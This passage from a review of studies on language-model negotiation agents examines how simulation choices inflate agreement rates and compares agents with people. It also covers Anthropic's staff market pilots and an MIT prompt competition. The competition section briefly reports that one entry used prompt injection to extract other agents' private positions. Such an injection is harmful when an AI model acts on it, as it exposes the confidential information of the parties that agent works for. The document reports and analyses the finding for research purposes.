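In both studies, giving agents more information did little without a change in how they used it. Andric's agents benefited from writing notes but not from a digest of the talks. The agents with trust scores knew whom to distrust but still voted no until the guidance covered how to use that knowledge.

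The studies disagree about whether an agent has to produce the information itself. With guidance, scores that a program calculated worked about as well as scores that the model worked out, and so did scores replayed from other episodes. This suggests that Andric's digest may have failed because the prompt didn't explain what to conclude from it. Writing five fields about concessions and open issues may also act as an instruction, by directing the agent's attention to what a deal would need.

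Instructions don't always help the agent that receives them. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, the same kind of task that Venkit and colleagues used, and told one or both sides what the other cared about. They scored each side's result from 0, the point where it would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score in completed deals rose from 0.65 to 0.72, and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The sellers used what they knew to please the buyer, conceding on the terms the buyer valued and rarely getting anything in return.

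The researchers then required both agents to write a plan before each offer, naming one thing to give and one thing to ask for. When both sides were informed, the plans brought the deals no closer to the best available ones. Failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, but that difference of seven episodes in 100 could be chance. Cosentino and colleagues found that each side's plan was often sensible on its own but clashed with the other's.

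The trust guidance supported a simpler decision. Voters only had to choose yes or no, and the guidance gave them a recommendation and a reason for it. The trade plan only set a format, so each agent still had to work out which of ten terms were worth giving up and what the other side would do next.

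## Simplifications that make agreement look easier

Notes, trust scores and guidance affect how an agent uses what it learns during the talks. Researchers decide how much the agent has to find out for itself and how difficult the other side is. Most experiments simplify at least one of these, which usually makes agreement easier than it would be for a company's agent dealing with a stranger. Some simplifications only change who gets the surplus, and a few make agreement harder.

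### One model writing both sides

A researcher can ask a single model to write a whole negotiation, the way a playwright writes a scene. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared this method with two others. They used 90 social scenarios in which two characters have private goals. For example, one character is selling an antique chair for $100 and the other hopes to get it for $80. They ran the scenarios in three modes:

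- In script mode, one model sees the goals and secrets of both characters and writes the entire conversation at once.
- In agents mode, two copies of the model take turns, and each sees only its own character's information. Most bargaining studies work this way.
- In mindreaders mode, two copies also take turns, but each sees the other character's goals and secrets as well.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B to run 450 conversations per model in each mode, and GPT-4 judged the results. When the characters haggled over second-hand goods, 94% of the scripts ended in a deal, compared with 30% of the conversations between separate agents. This 64-point gap is larger than the one between the best and worst models in TERMS-Bench.

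Access to the other side's secrets explains only part of the difference. In a cooperative task, where two strangers had to find a mutual friend, the mindreaders did about as well as the scripts. In the haggling scenarios they did significantly worse than the scripts at reaching their goals, since they still had to deal with a separate agent that could refuse.

The agents' 30% agreement rate may not be the right one either. The characters have target prices but no limits, so we can't tell how many of the scripted agreements should have been refused or how many possible deals the agents missed. The scripts' 94% rate is still poor evidence of negotiating skill, because a writer who controls both characters can make them agree.

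Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and then had it play the characters separately again. Its deal rate rose from 30% to 93%. They attribute this to the agreeable style of the scripts, not to better negotiating, so a company that trains a negotiator on invented dialogues may get more deals without getting a better negotiator. They also found that papers often don't report whether the conversations were scripted or the characters were played separately. For one well-known simulation from 2023, they had to read the source code to find out.

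These results come from models that are now very old, but script mode still has an advantage. According to *Resonant Minds* (2026), a script writer with full information did better on goals and fluency than agents with limited information, though it was poor at keeping the characters' secrets.

### Showing separate agents the other side's limit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, kept the two agents separate and varied only what each knew about the other's reservation price. An agent knew either the exact price or only the range it came from. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each sent a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers ran 80 negotiations per condition with each of five models, and the same model always played both sides.

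Between 97.5% and 100% of the negotiations ended in a deal in every condition, so disclosure had almost no effect on the agreement rate. It did change how the agents divided the surplus. The table shows the buyer's average share:

| Model | Both know the other's limit | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
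| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

The better-informed side got less of the surplus here, although theory predicts that it gets most of it. The uninformed agents opened with prices beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of the negotiations, apparently because they didn't know that limit. The informed agents opened more softly and conceded more.

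The design could hardly have detected an effect on the agreement rate, though. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit is always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. Even an "uninformed" agent, which knows only the other side's range, can therefore work out from the start that $2.10 is acceptable to any counterpart it might face.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, left more uncertainty. In their bargaining game, the buyer's value and the seller's cost can each be anything from 20 to 100 as far as the agents know. The researchers compared telling the agents only whether a profitable deal exists with telling them both exact numbers. They scored each result as

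4 × (*v* − *p*) × (*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²,

where *v* is the buyer's value, *c* the seller's cost and *p* the price. An even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. With limits of 80 and 100, a price of 90 scores 1, a price of 95 scores 0.75 and a price of 99 scores 0.19.

With exact numbers, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. If Grok 4.7 closed every deal, its score of 0.17 would mean one side typically took about 96% of the surplus.

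Disclosure did more harm in a small auction, where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. With exact figures, the agents demanded better prices, and profitable trades fell through because some buyers offered less than sellers asked.

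Giving agents the other side's secrets does not reliably make agreement easier. It can raise the joint gain with one model and lower it with another. Only using a single writer has a large effect in a clear direction, and the evidence for the size of that effect comes from the 2024 models.

### A briefing that contains the answer

In the six-party game, each party's scores are secret, so the lead negotiator is supposed to learn what the others need by talking to them. García and colleagues noticed that the shared briefing gives much of this away. It names the parties, and we can guess what an "Environmental League" wants. It also says that the league fears for local dolphins and sea lions, and that other cities want compensation for the tourists they expect to lose. The lead negotiator can infer that the cities would reject a package without compensation, and offer them $300 million instead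 of the $600 million maximum.

To test how much the talks contribute, the researchers removed the other five agents. In one version, the lead negotiator received the opening package, reasoned once and proposed a final package. In another, it prompted itself six times and revised its plan as it went. The program scored the final package in the usual way. These are the results for GPT-4o Mini, with ten runs per row:

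| Set-up | Final package passes | All six satisfied | Acceptable package at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents talking | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Lead negotiator alone, six calls | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Lead negotiator alone, one call | 90% | 0% | 90% |

One agent working alone did as well as six agents that negotiated. Qwen 2.5 32B also found a passing package on its own, but it gives the same answer every time in this set-up, so its result counts as one observation, not ten.

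García and colleagues conclude that the game doesn't measure communication or negotiation. Their evidence supports this for the best prompt, but some other results are less clear. With a longer prompt that also asked for score calculations and several draft packages, GPT-4o Mini passed in 70% of runs with six agents and in 30% alone. With ten runs each, the difference could be due to chance. In the greedy version of the game, Qwen's six agents found a passing package in 30% of runs, while the lead negotiator alone never found one. Qwen's agents also satisfied all six parties in 30% of runs with the best prompt, and the lone negotiator did not. Talking may matter most when a package has to satisfy everyone or when the parties are less willing to compromise.

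Two-party bargaining can be checked in the same way. In TERMS-Bench, the fixed 30% rule serves as the check, and it closed almost every feasible deal without taking any messages into account.

Agents can also give information away by accident. In the six-party game, an agent writes its private reasoning and its public answer in one reply and separates them with tags. If it uses the tags wrongly, the original program can send the private part to everyone. García and colleagues counted how often replies broke this format:

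| Model | Replies with broken format | Public messages that a model judged to leak private information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 2.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 31.5% |

The first measure somewhat overstates the problem because it also counts replies whose only fault is missing tags around a proposed deal. The second can miss leaks because the judging model checked for confidential scores but not for leaked plans. That probably explains the large gap between the two measures for Qwen 2.5 7B.

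The models that leaked the most reasoning had some of the lowest success rates, even though leaks should help the lead negotiator find an acceptable package. Perhaps a model that can't keep to the format also loses offers and confuses the other agents. Leakage can't explain GPT-4o Mini's 80% success rate, because that model leaked no reasoning.

### Simulated people

Many companies will want agents that negotiate with people, and testing them is much cheaper if a model plays the person. Two 2026 studies examined how realistic these simulated people are in customer service. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps a customer, normally played by a language model, with tasks such as returning a purchase. A program then checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the right state.

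*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the customer in 165 tasks. The agent they dealt with was always GPT-5.2. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained polite wording such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3% of people's messages. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's.

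The simulated customers also gave more information without being asked. In one task, GPT-4o played a customer returning an air purifier. It gave a name and postcode in full sentences, explained that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. A person in the same role typed fragments, answered only what the agent asked, and needed eight turns.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its completion rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people. The rate was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following complicated instructions.

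Prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration did not make it more like people overall. On 50 tasks, its similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people.

The other study found a smaller average error. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 shopping tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks that GPT-4o, as the agent, always failed with a simulated customer to tasks that it always completed, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the same agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks. The simulated customers were again more polite than people, using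 polite wording in 39.2% of messages compared with 19.9%.

The average difference was small, but there were errors in both directions. On tasks that the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Part of this is a statistical effect, because the simulated success rates come from only five runs per task, and an agent that fails all five may still have a real chance of completing the task.

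The agent's success rate also depended on which people took part. It succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The choice of simulator mattered almost as much. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

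These numbers don't carry over directly to bargaining. A customer who wants a refund benefits from giving the agent its order number, but a buyer who reveals its limit loses money. Models seem to respond to this difference. In the study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a model judged how honest the informed agents were about their own limits, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. So we should not expect simulated buyers to volunteer their limits the way simulated customers volunteer their postcodes.

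Patience probably does carry over. Simulated customers rarely became annoyed or accusatory, whereas a person who gets annoyed can leave a negotiation. The uninformed agents in the same study were also fairly trusting, with averages of 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale from 0 to 4. Polite, trusting counterparts should make an agent's agreement rate look better than it would be with people. The strongest network of Lewis and colleagues, a much weaker system than current models, agreed far less often with people than with another network. The size of the effect for current models needs a separate test.

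### The rules of the game

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that interaction rules, turn order and the information agents start with can dominate a simulation's results. Several of these choices are common in bargaining studies, but not all of them affect the agreement rate.

Many studies include only negotiations where a deal acceptable to both sides is possible. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) uses a seller who needs at least $225,000 and a buyer who can pay up to $235,000. The bargaining games of Miceli-Barone and colleagues and of Erdogan and colleagues also always have a price that is profitable for both sides, as does the supply contract of Liang and Xu. Leaving out negotiations where no such deal exists raises the agreement rate and hides false agreements, in which an agent accepts a deal it should refuse.

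TERMS-Bench gives an estimate of this effect, because no deal is possible in a third of its episodes. The rule that concedes 30% per offer reaches a deal in 99.9% of the feasible episodes and in none of the others, so its rate over all episodes is about 67%. Dropping the infeasible episodes raises the reported rate by 33 points without changing how the rule bargains. Bergemann and colleagues use a more realistic design, in which neither side knows whether a deal is possible and both have to work it out from the talks.

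Another simplification is to give agents the formulas for their payoffs. Liang and Xu's prompts include the profit formulas, the possible levels of demand and both sides' discount factors. They point out that this tests whether agents can act on a known problem, not whether they can work out what the problem is. A real purchasing agent might have to estimate demand from sales records and guess how impatient the supplier is.

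No experiment here removes the formulas to measure how much they help, but agents would probably make more losing deals without them. The older models made many losing deals even with the formulas. Liang and Xu also cite a study of human retailers and model suppliers in which the suppliers needed an explicit minimum profit to bargain stably.

Some researchers also fix the opening offers, as in the balloon game and the six-party game. This probably raises the agreement rate, because an agent cannot open so aggressively that the other side leaves. It also partly sets the price before the agents start. Cosentino and colleagues found that the opening offers largely determined the final terms in their car negotiations and had more influence than what each side valued.

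Which side opens seems to matter less for agreement. Liang and Xu's agents reached a deal in 98.4% of negotiations when the buyer opened and 99.4% when the seller did. Zhang and colleagues balance out any effect of opening in TERMS-Bench by having the agent under study open half of the episodes.

Using the same model on both sides is convenient, and most of the studies here do it, at least in their main tests. Liang and Xu's flagship models always reached a deal, whether they faced a copy of themselves or a rival model, so for strong models the choice of opponent mainly affects how the surplus is divided.

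Finally, most simulations don't penalize delay. In TERMS-Bench, the same deal is worth as much in the tenth round as in the first, and the counterpart's urgency changes its behaviour but not its payoff. Leaving out this penalty makes the agents look more efficient but has little effect on how often they agree. Discounting later payoffs reduced the joint gain of Liang and Xu's agents to 66.2% of the maximum, compared with 96.4% for the theoretical benchmark. They agreed in 98.0% of negotiations when both sides were patient and in 98.9% to 99.4% when one side was impatient.

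After discounting, Gemini-2.5-Flash came first with 79.3%, ahead of the flagship GPT-5.2 with 76.9%. Gemini-2.5-Flash was one of the older models in the study, but it settled in fewer rounds.

Negotiating also takes effort, even when nobody is in a hurry. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, accounts for this by treating a deal as worthwhile only if it leaves every party strictly better off than its BATNA. A party that would do equally well without the deal may reasonably prefer to walk away.

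### Set-ups that understate agents

Some simplifications make agents look less able to compromise than they are. In Andric's talks about regulations, agents almost never agreed until they could keep a notebook, and then they agreed in 78% of episodes.

The prompt can have a similar effect. García and colleagues tested GPT-4o Mini in the six-party game with six versions of the prompt. The final package passed in 30% of runs with the plainest version, which had no reasoning steps, and in 70 to 80% with the other five. A study that used only the plainest prompt would have made the model look like a much weaker negotiator.

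Strict formats also count against small models. Llama 2 13B failed to complete eight of its ten games because it kept producing irrelevant text. Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes wrote the word "answer" in bold instead of using the required tag, and the program couldn't read its offer. The original code also had a bug that affected models that did follow the format. The code ignored the tags around a proposed deal and searched the public message for option codes, so it could miss an offer if a model described a loan of 200 dollars instead of writing "option A2". García and colleagues fixed this before calculating their own results.

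Pairing a model with a copy of itself can also understate agreement. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), when goals conflicted, two different models often did better together than either did with its own copy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini reached a joint efficiency of 79.8%, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. This is possibly because two copies tend to make the same demands at the same time, while different models behave differently enough to avoid these clashes. The advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible, and the weaker model began to hold back the stronger one.

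### Checks for a reported agreement rate

A reader who sees an agreement rate can ask:

- Did separate agents play the two sides, and what did each know about the other's limits? If one model wrote everything, the rate is not evidence of negotiating skill.
- In how many episodes was no deal possible, and how many of those ended in a deal anyway?
- How many deals left a party worse off than no deal?
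- What rate does a simple baseline reach, such as a fixed concession rule or one agent that talks to nobody?
- Was the counterpart a copy of the same model, a different model, a program or a person?
- Did the prompt tell the agents to compromise, or give them their opening offers?
- How did the researchers count unreadable replies and crashed runs?
- How many episodes were there, and would the conclusion survive if a few of them had gone the other way?

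## Comparison with people, and trades made on their behalf

Whether an agent that wins 60% of the possible gain is doing well depends on what people win in the same negotiation. *LLM Rationalis?* points out that matched comparisons between agents and people are rare, and the two described here used models from 2024 and 2025. Researchers can also let agents bargain for people over things those people really own, and then ask whether those people got what they wanted.

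### People, models and programs in one trading game

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had three players trade coloured chips. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For each other colour, every player draws a private value between $0.10 and $1.00, and knows only that the others' values fall in the same range. Different versions of the game have two, three or four colours.

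On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or refuse at the same time. If both accept, the program picks one of them at random. Each player proposes three times, so a game lasts nine turns. The players exchange offers but no messages.

Suppose two players both value a green chip at $0.50, but the first values a blue chip at $0.20 and the second values it at $0.90. The first gives the second five blue chips for five green ones. The first player gives up $1.00 and receives $2.50, a gain of $1.50. The second gives up $2.50 and receives $4.50, a gain of $2.00. The joint gain of $3.50 is five times the $0.70 difference in how they value a blue chip.

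Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and put them in 72 groups of three. Each group played two games, for a total of 144 games and 1,296 proposals. Participants received $4 plus their gains from one of the two games, so careless trades reduced their pay. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with three copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, or a program written for this game.

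The program is Bayesian. It starts by treating every combination of the other players' values as equally likely, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. It assumes that the others accept any profitable trade, and after each answer it discards the values that don't fit. For example, if it offers four green chips ($2.00) for five blue ones and both players refuse, it rules out values below $0.40 per blue chip for both of them.

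The benchmark is the largest total gain that someone who knew every player's values could arrange without leaving any player worse off. No group can expect to reach it when each player knows only their own values.

| Players | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| Bayesian programs | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

The ranges cover the three versions of the game. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o reached 62% and people 59%, a negligible difference. Prompting the models to draft several proposals and then choose one did not help either of them much.

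People and GPT-4o reached these similar totals in different ways. People mostly proposed trades that would earn them something, at about one chip for one. The models proposed trades that earned them little and more often lost them money, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one. Other copies of the model accepted most of these offers, while people's offers were refused more often. The Bayesian programs bargained hardest, usually asking for more chips than they gave, and their offers were often refused.

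The group total does not show how generous an offer is. If the player who values blue at $0.90 pays five green chips for one blue chip, that player loses $1.60, but the joint gain is $0.70, the same as if the price were one green chip. In a game among three copies of a generous model, each copy also receives generous offers, which recover part of its losses. An agent that traded this way with strangers on behalf of a principal would just lose the money. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who realise they face such a model may start to bargain harder.

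By trading generously early on, the models also used up chips they needed later. In one example from the study, a player swaps nine red chips for nine blue ones and gains $1.80. On the next turn, another player offers ten blue chips for ten red ones. The first player would have gained $2.00 from that trade but has only one red chip left. GPT-4o often missed better trades this way.

Qian and colleagues interpret the one-for-one offers as a sign that people care about fairness. But when people were asked about their strategy, they mentioned maximising profit in 112 answers and cooperation in 56. One-for-one trades are also the easiest to work out, and people reported no more effort with four colours of chip than with two, which suggests they were using a rule of thumb. The players value the chips differently, so trading equal numbers does not give them equal gains.

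Each group contained only one kind of player, so the Bayesian programs met only opponents that behaved exactly as the programs assumed. The programs would probably do worse with people, who sometimes refuse profitable offers they consider unfair. Another limit is that the models are old. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these could not reliably propose valid trades.

### A house with a $10,000 range

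*LLM Rationalis?* compares how people and models negotiate the price of a house. The seller needs at least $225,000, the buyer can pay up to $235,000, and both know the asking price is $240,000. The human negotiations come from a dataset that Heddaya and colleagues published in 2023. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated 100 times with a copy of itself.

| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus at that price |
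|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

If the median price was the seller's minimum, the seller gained nothing above that minimum in at least half of the deals. All four models aimed for $225,000 as buyers, and three of them often revealed their minimum early as sellers, against their instructions. When negotiators could exchange only numbers, people again settled at $230,000, and no model's median moved by more than $500.

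The models also adjusted poorly to bargaining power. The researchers rewrote the prompts so that one or both sides had a good or bad alternative to a deal and little or much time. GPT-4o-mini's median price stayed at $225,000 in all six versions that included details about the house and its neighbours. The median for o4-mini was $235,000, the buyer's limit, both when the buyer was strong and when the seller was weak. GPT-4.1-mini responded more to the background details than to bargaining power. Its median was between $230,000 and $233,800 with the details, and $225,000 in every version without them.

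The study concludes that better models do not negotiate better, but results from four small models from one company cannot support this. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 won 69% of the surplus and GPT-4o-mini won 19%. Settling in the middle of the range is also not a sign of skill, since a seller who always does so gives up half of the surplus. A buyer's principal would be very happy with a price of $225,000, but the sellers' leaks suggest that the low prices came more from weak selling than from strong buying.

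Replacing people with simulated ones can also mislead researchers about what influences a negotiation. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) tested hiring negotiations with both simulated and real people. In simulation, the person's personality had the largest effect on the results, and changes to the AI had little. With real users, changes to the AI had the largest effect and personality had little. Making the AI more transparent about itself could help real users in low-stakes talks but damaged their trust when the stakes were high. A company that tuned its agent only on simulated counterparts might therefore dismiss changes that matter to real users.

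### A market for the staff's belongings

In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents did all the bargaining for volunteers from the company's San Francisco office, who each received $100 to spend. The agents worked from short interviews the volunteers had with Claude, and for a week they advertised and haggled in a Slack channel. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff. It calls the project a pilot with a self-selected group, and says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Colleagues also have reasons to be pleasant to each other that strangers lack. For that reason, one participant asked the agent not to come across as a haggler.

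An agreement rate makes little sense in such a market. The 186 deals covered at most 37% of the more than 500 items on offer, but nobody can say how many of the unsold items were negotiated over without a deal and how many interested no one.

The more useful results come from running the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person was randomly assigned either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. One of the Opus-only runs was the real market, in which participants exchanged the goods. They learned which run was real only after rating all four.

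| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher (p = 0.057) |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower |

Each price difference is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In the clearest case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 with a Haiku agent and $65 with an Opus agent.

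Much of this advantage is relative, because a seller's extra $2.68 is money that a buyer loses. If everyone switched to the better model, the gains on price would almost cancel out. The real run produced 186 of the four runs' 782 deals, slightly below the average of 199 for the other three. These totals give no sign that an all-Opus market trades more, and some of the extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed runs may have come at the expense of Haiku users.

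The people with worse agents did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred the results of the Opus run. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference. A company could not have used this survey of customer satisfaction to tell whether its agents bargained well.

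### Books in six offices

*Project Swap*, which Anthropic published on September 24, 2026, is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books with one another. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. The participants and models were again Anthropic's own.

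Unlike Project Deal, this design also had each person and their agent rank ten books. On average, the two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27, while guessing would match 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but the agent was still wrong about its principal's preference in almost two pairs out of five.

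According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Most failures in simulations are different, since the prompt states exactly what each outcome is worth. An agent that plays its simulated role perfectly could still have this problem when trading for real people.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal.

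### 253 prompts for one model

For a negotiation competition at MIT, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries through LinkedIn and negotiation courses. Each person wrote a prompt for an agent, and all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other. The three scenarios were the price of a chair, a lease between a landlord and a tenant, and a job offer.

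The 2025 paper reports about 120,000 negotiations, while the trade-press report by PYMNTS gives more than 180,000. The higher figure may come from a fuller set of data, since all 253 agents playing both roles against one another in all three scenarios would have produced 253 × 252 × 3 = 191,268 negotiations.

The competitors could first practise on the sale of a lamp, and later also on a lease. A trial round on an undisclosed scenario, the sale of a table, let them check whether a prompt worked beyond the case they had practised on. They then had five days to revise their entries. The organisers warned them not to tailor a prompt to one scenario.

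Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and competitive tactics. Agents with warm prompts reached deals more often. In the lease and job scenarios they also earned more points in total, although they earned fewer per deal. Dominant agents earned more per deal but created less joint value, and their agreement rate was not significantly different from that of less dominant agents.

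In those two scenarios, warmth raised the agreement rate by more than it lowered the gain per deal. The rate had plenty of room to rise because GPT-4o-mini often fails to reach a deal. The agent with the best overall result agreed in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition. Recent models already close almost every feasible deal over price, so warmth could hardly raise their agreement rate and would probably still lower their gain per deal.

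The scores describe prompts that people wrote themselves. Someone who writes a warm prompt may also write a clearer one, and the analysis adjusts only for dominance. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, therefore propose assigning warmth and dominance to agents directly, in small steps. They also note that studies of people have had mixed results on warmth: one found that it hurt the results of people bargaining over price, and another found that displays of positive emotion made deals more likely. Both findings can be true if warmth has the two opposite effects that appeared in the competition.

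Technique mattered as well as tone. The best overall entry told the agent to reason at length before the talks about its role, the value of each issue, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities. It also told the agent to keep that reasoning hidden. The entry ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for value claimed. The entry that claimed the most value used prompt injection to extract the other agents' positions, then answered any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from a popular book on negotiation. It did not win because the ranking also counted ratings from its counterparts, which put it in the bottom 4% of entries.

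It is uncertain whether people would react like these counterparts. The organisers had 259 people play 1,550 negotiations against the agents, and people's and agents' ratings of the experience correlated moderately, at 0.54. This correlation concerns satisfaction, not prices or agreement. The organisers estimate that reliably ranking the agents against people needs at least 100 negotiations per agent, or about 25,000 in all, but they had only about six per agent.

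### The model, the prompt or the person

The findings seem to conflict on what determines how well an agent bargains. In Anthropic's two projects, the model mattered most. In the competition, agents running on the same model with different prompts ranged from the top to the bottom of every measure. The person writing the prompt may also matter. In 2025, Imas, Lee and Misra ran an experimental marketplace in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. According to Qian and colleagues, the results varied more than when people negotiated directly. Anthropic cites the same work as finding that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how their agents performed, and says this is somewhat in tension with its own result.

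The studies disagree partly because they varied different things. All the agents in the competition used the same model, so the model could not explain any difference between them. Project Deal compared its maker's strongest and smallest models, while the same interviewer wrote up everyone's wishes. A factor that varies a lot in an experiment will usually look more important than one that barely varies. Neither design shows which factor matters more in general.

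The prompts were also written differently. Competitors had days, feedback and prizes, and could add procedures for planning and for defending against tricks. Anthropic's employees gave interviews lasting a few minutes, and some of their requests had no commercial purpose. One asked for and got an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Claude turned each interview into a prompt, which probably also reduced the effect of differences in how well people can instruct a model. Those differences would have shown up where people wrote the prompts themselves.

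In Project Deal, the evidence that instructions don't matter is weaker than the evidence that the model does. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Those participants' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, close to the 6.6-point advantage of having Opus instead of Haiku. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the one for instructions is much less certain (p = 0.43). The model comparison could use the same seller's results with Opus and with Haiku. The instruction comparison had to use different people with different belongings, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

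Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more for the items they sold. This difference almost vanished once Anthropic accounted for their asking prices in the interviews, which were about $26 higher. Controlling for asking price is a sensible way to isolate the effect of tone. But the asking price is also an instruction from the person, and it affected the sale price. The result is therefore compatible with the view that the principal matters, if that includes the prices they set as well as the manner they request.

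Prompts may help weaker models more than stronger ones. GPT-4o-mini does not reliably plan or keep to its limits, so a prompt that explains how to do both can help it. A stronger model may do much of this unprompted. The feedback studies partly fit this pattern. A formula in the prompt produced many more deals with older models, but mainly better prices with the two strongest newer ones. Vaccaro and Curhan also warn that a persona's effect may depend on the underlying model and the setting. Their competition and Anthropic's projects used different models and settings.

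In Project Swap, changing the model made more difference than rewording the instructions on how an agent should trade. The market's main weakness, however, was what the agents didn't know about the people they represented. Those people therefore matter a great deal as a source of information about what is worth having, even if their advice on tactics does not.

### When the deal suits the agent but not its principal

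Some of what a principal wants can get lost at several steps before the agent makes a deal. The principal may not know or mention everything that matters. The interview records part of what they say, the prompt condenses it further, and the agent negotiates from the prompt. The agent can therefore make a deal that fully satisfies the prompt but that the principal would have refused.

Suppose two agents in the book market swap books because each judges that its principal would prefer the other's. If each is right 61% of the time, independently of the other, both principals gain in 0.61 × 0.61 = 37% of such swaps, both lose in 0.39 × 0.39 = 15%, and one gains while the other loses in the remaining 48%. Real agents should do better, because they can look for swaps in which the preference seems strong. But both agents count every swap as a success, so the agreement rate could be 100% however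 often the principals lose.

The automatic check that Liang and Xu recommend would not catch such mistakes, because it only compares a deal with the agent's limit. The duplicate snowboard in Project Deal would pass if the price was low enough, because no payoff formula included the fact that the person the agent represented already had one.

An agent can also bargain badly in ways that its principal never sees. The agent with the cowboy's voice followed its style instructions exactly, but it announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike. The seller asked for $75, and they settled at $65. It is impossible to say whether the buyer would have paid less without the announcement, but a negotiator who names a maximum at the start gives up information and gets nothing in return.

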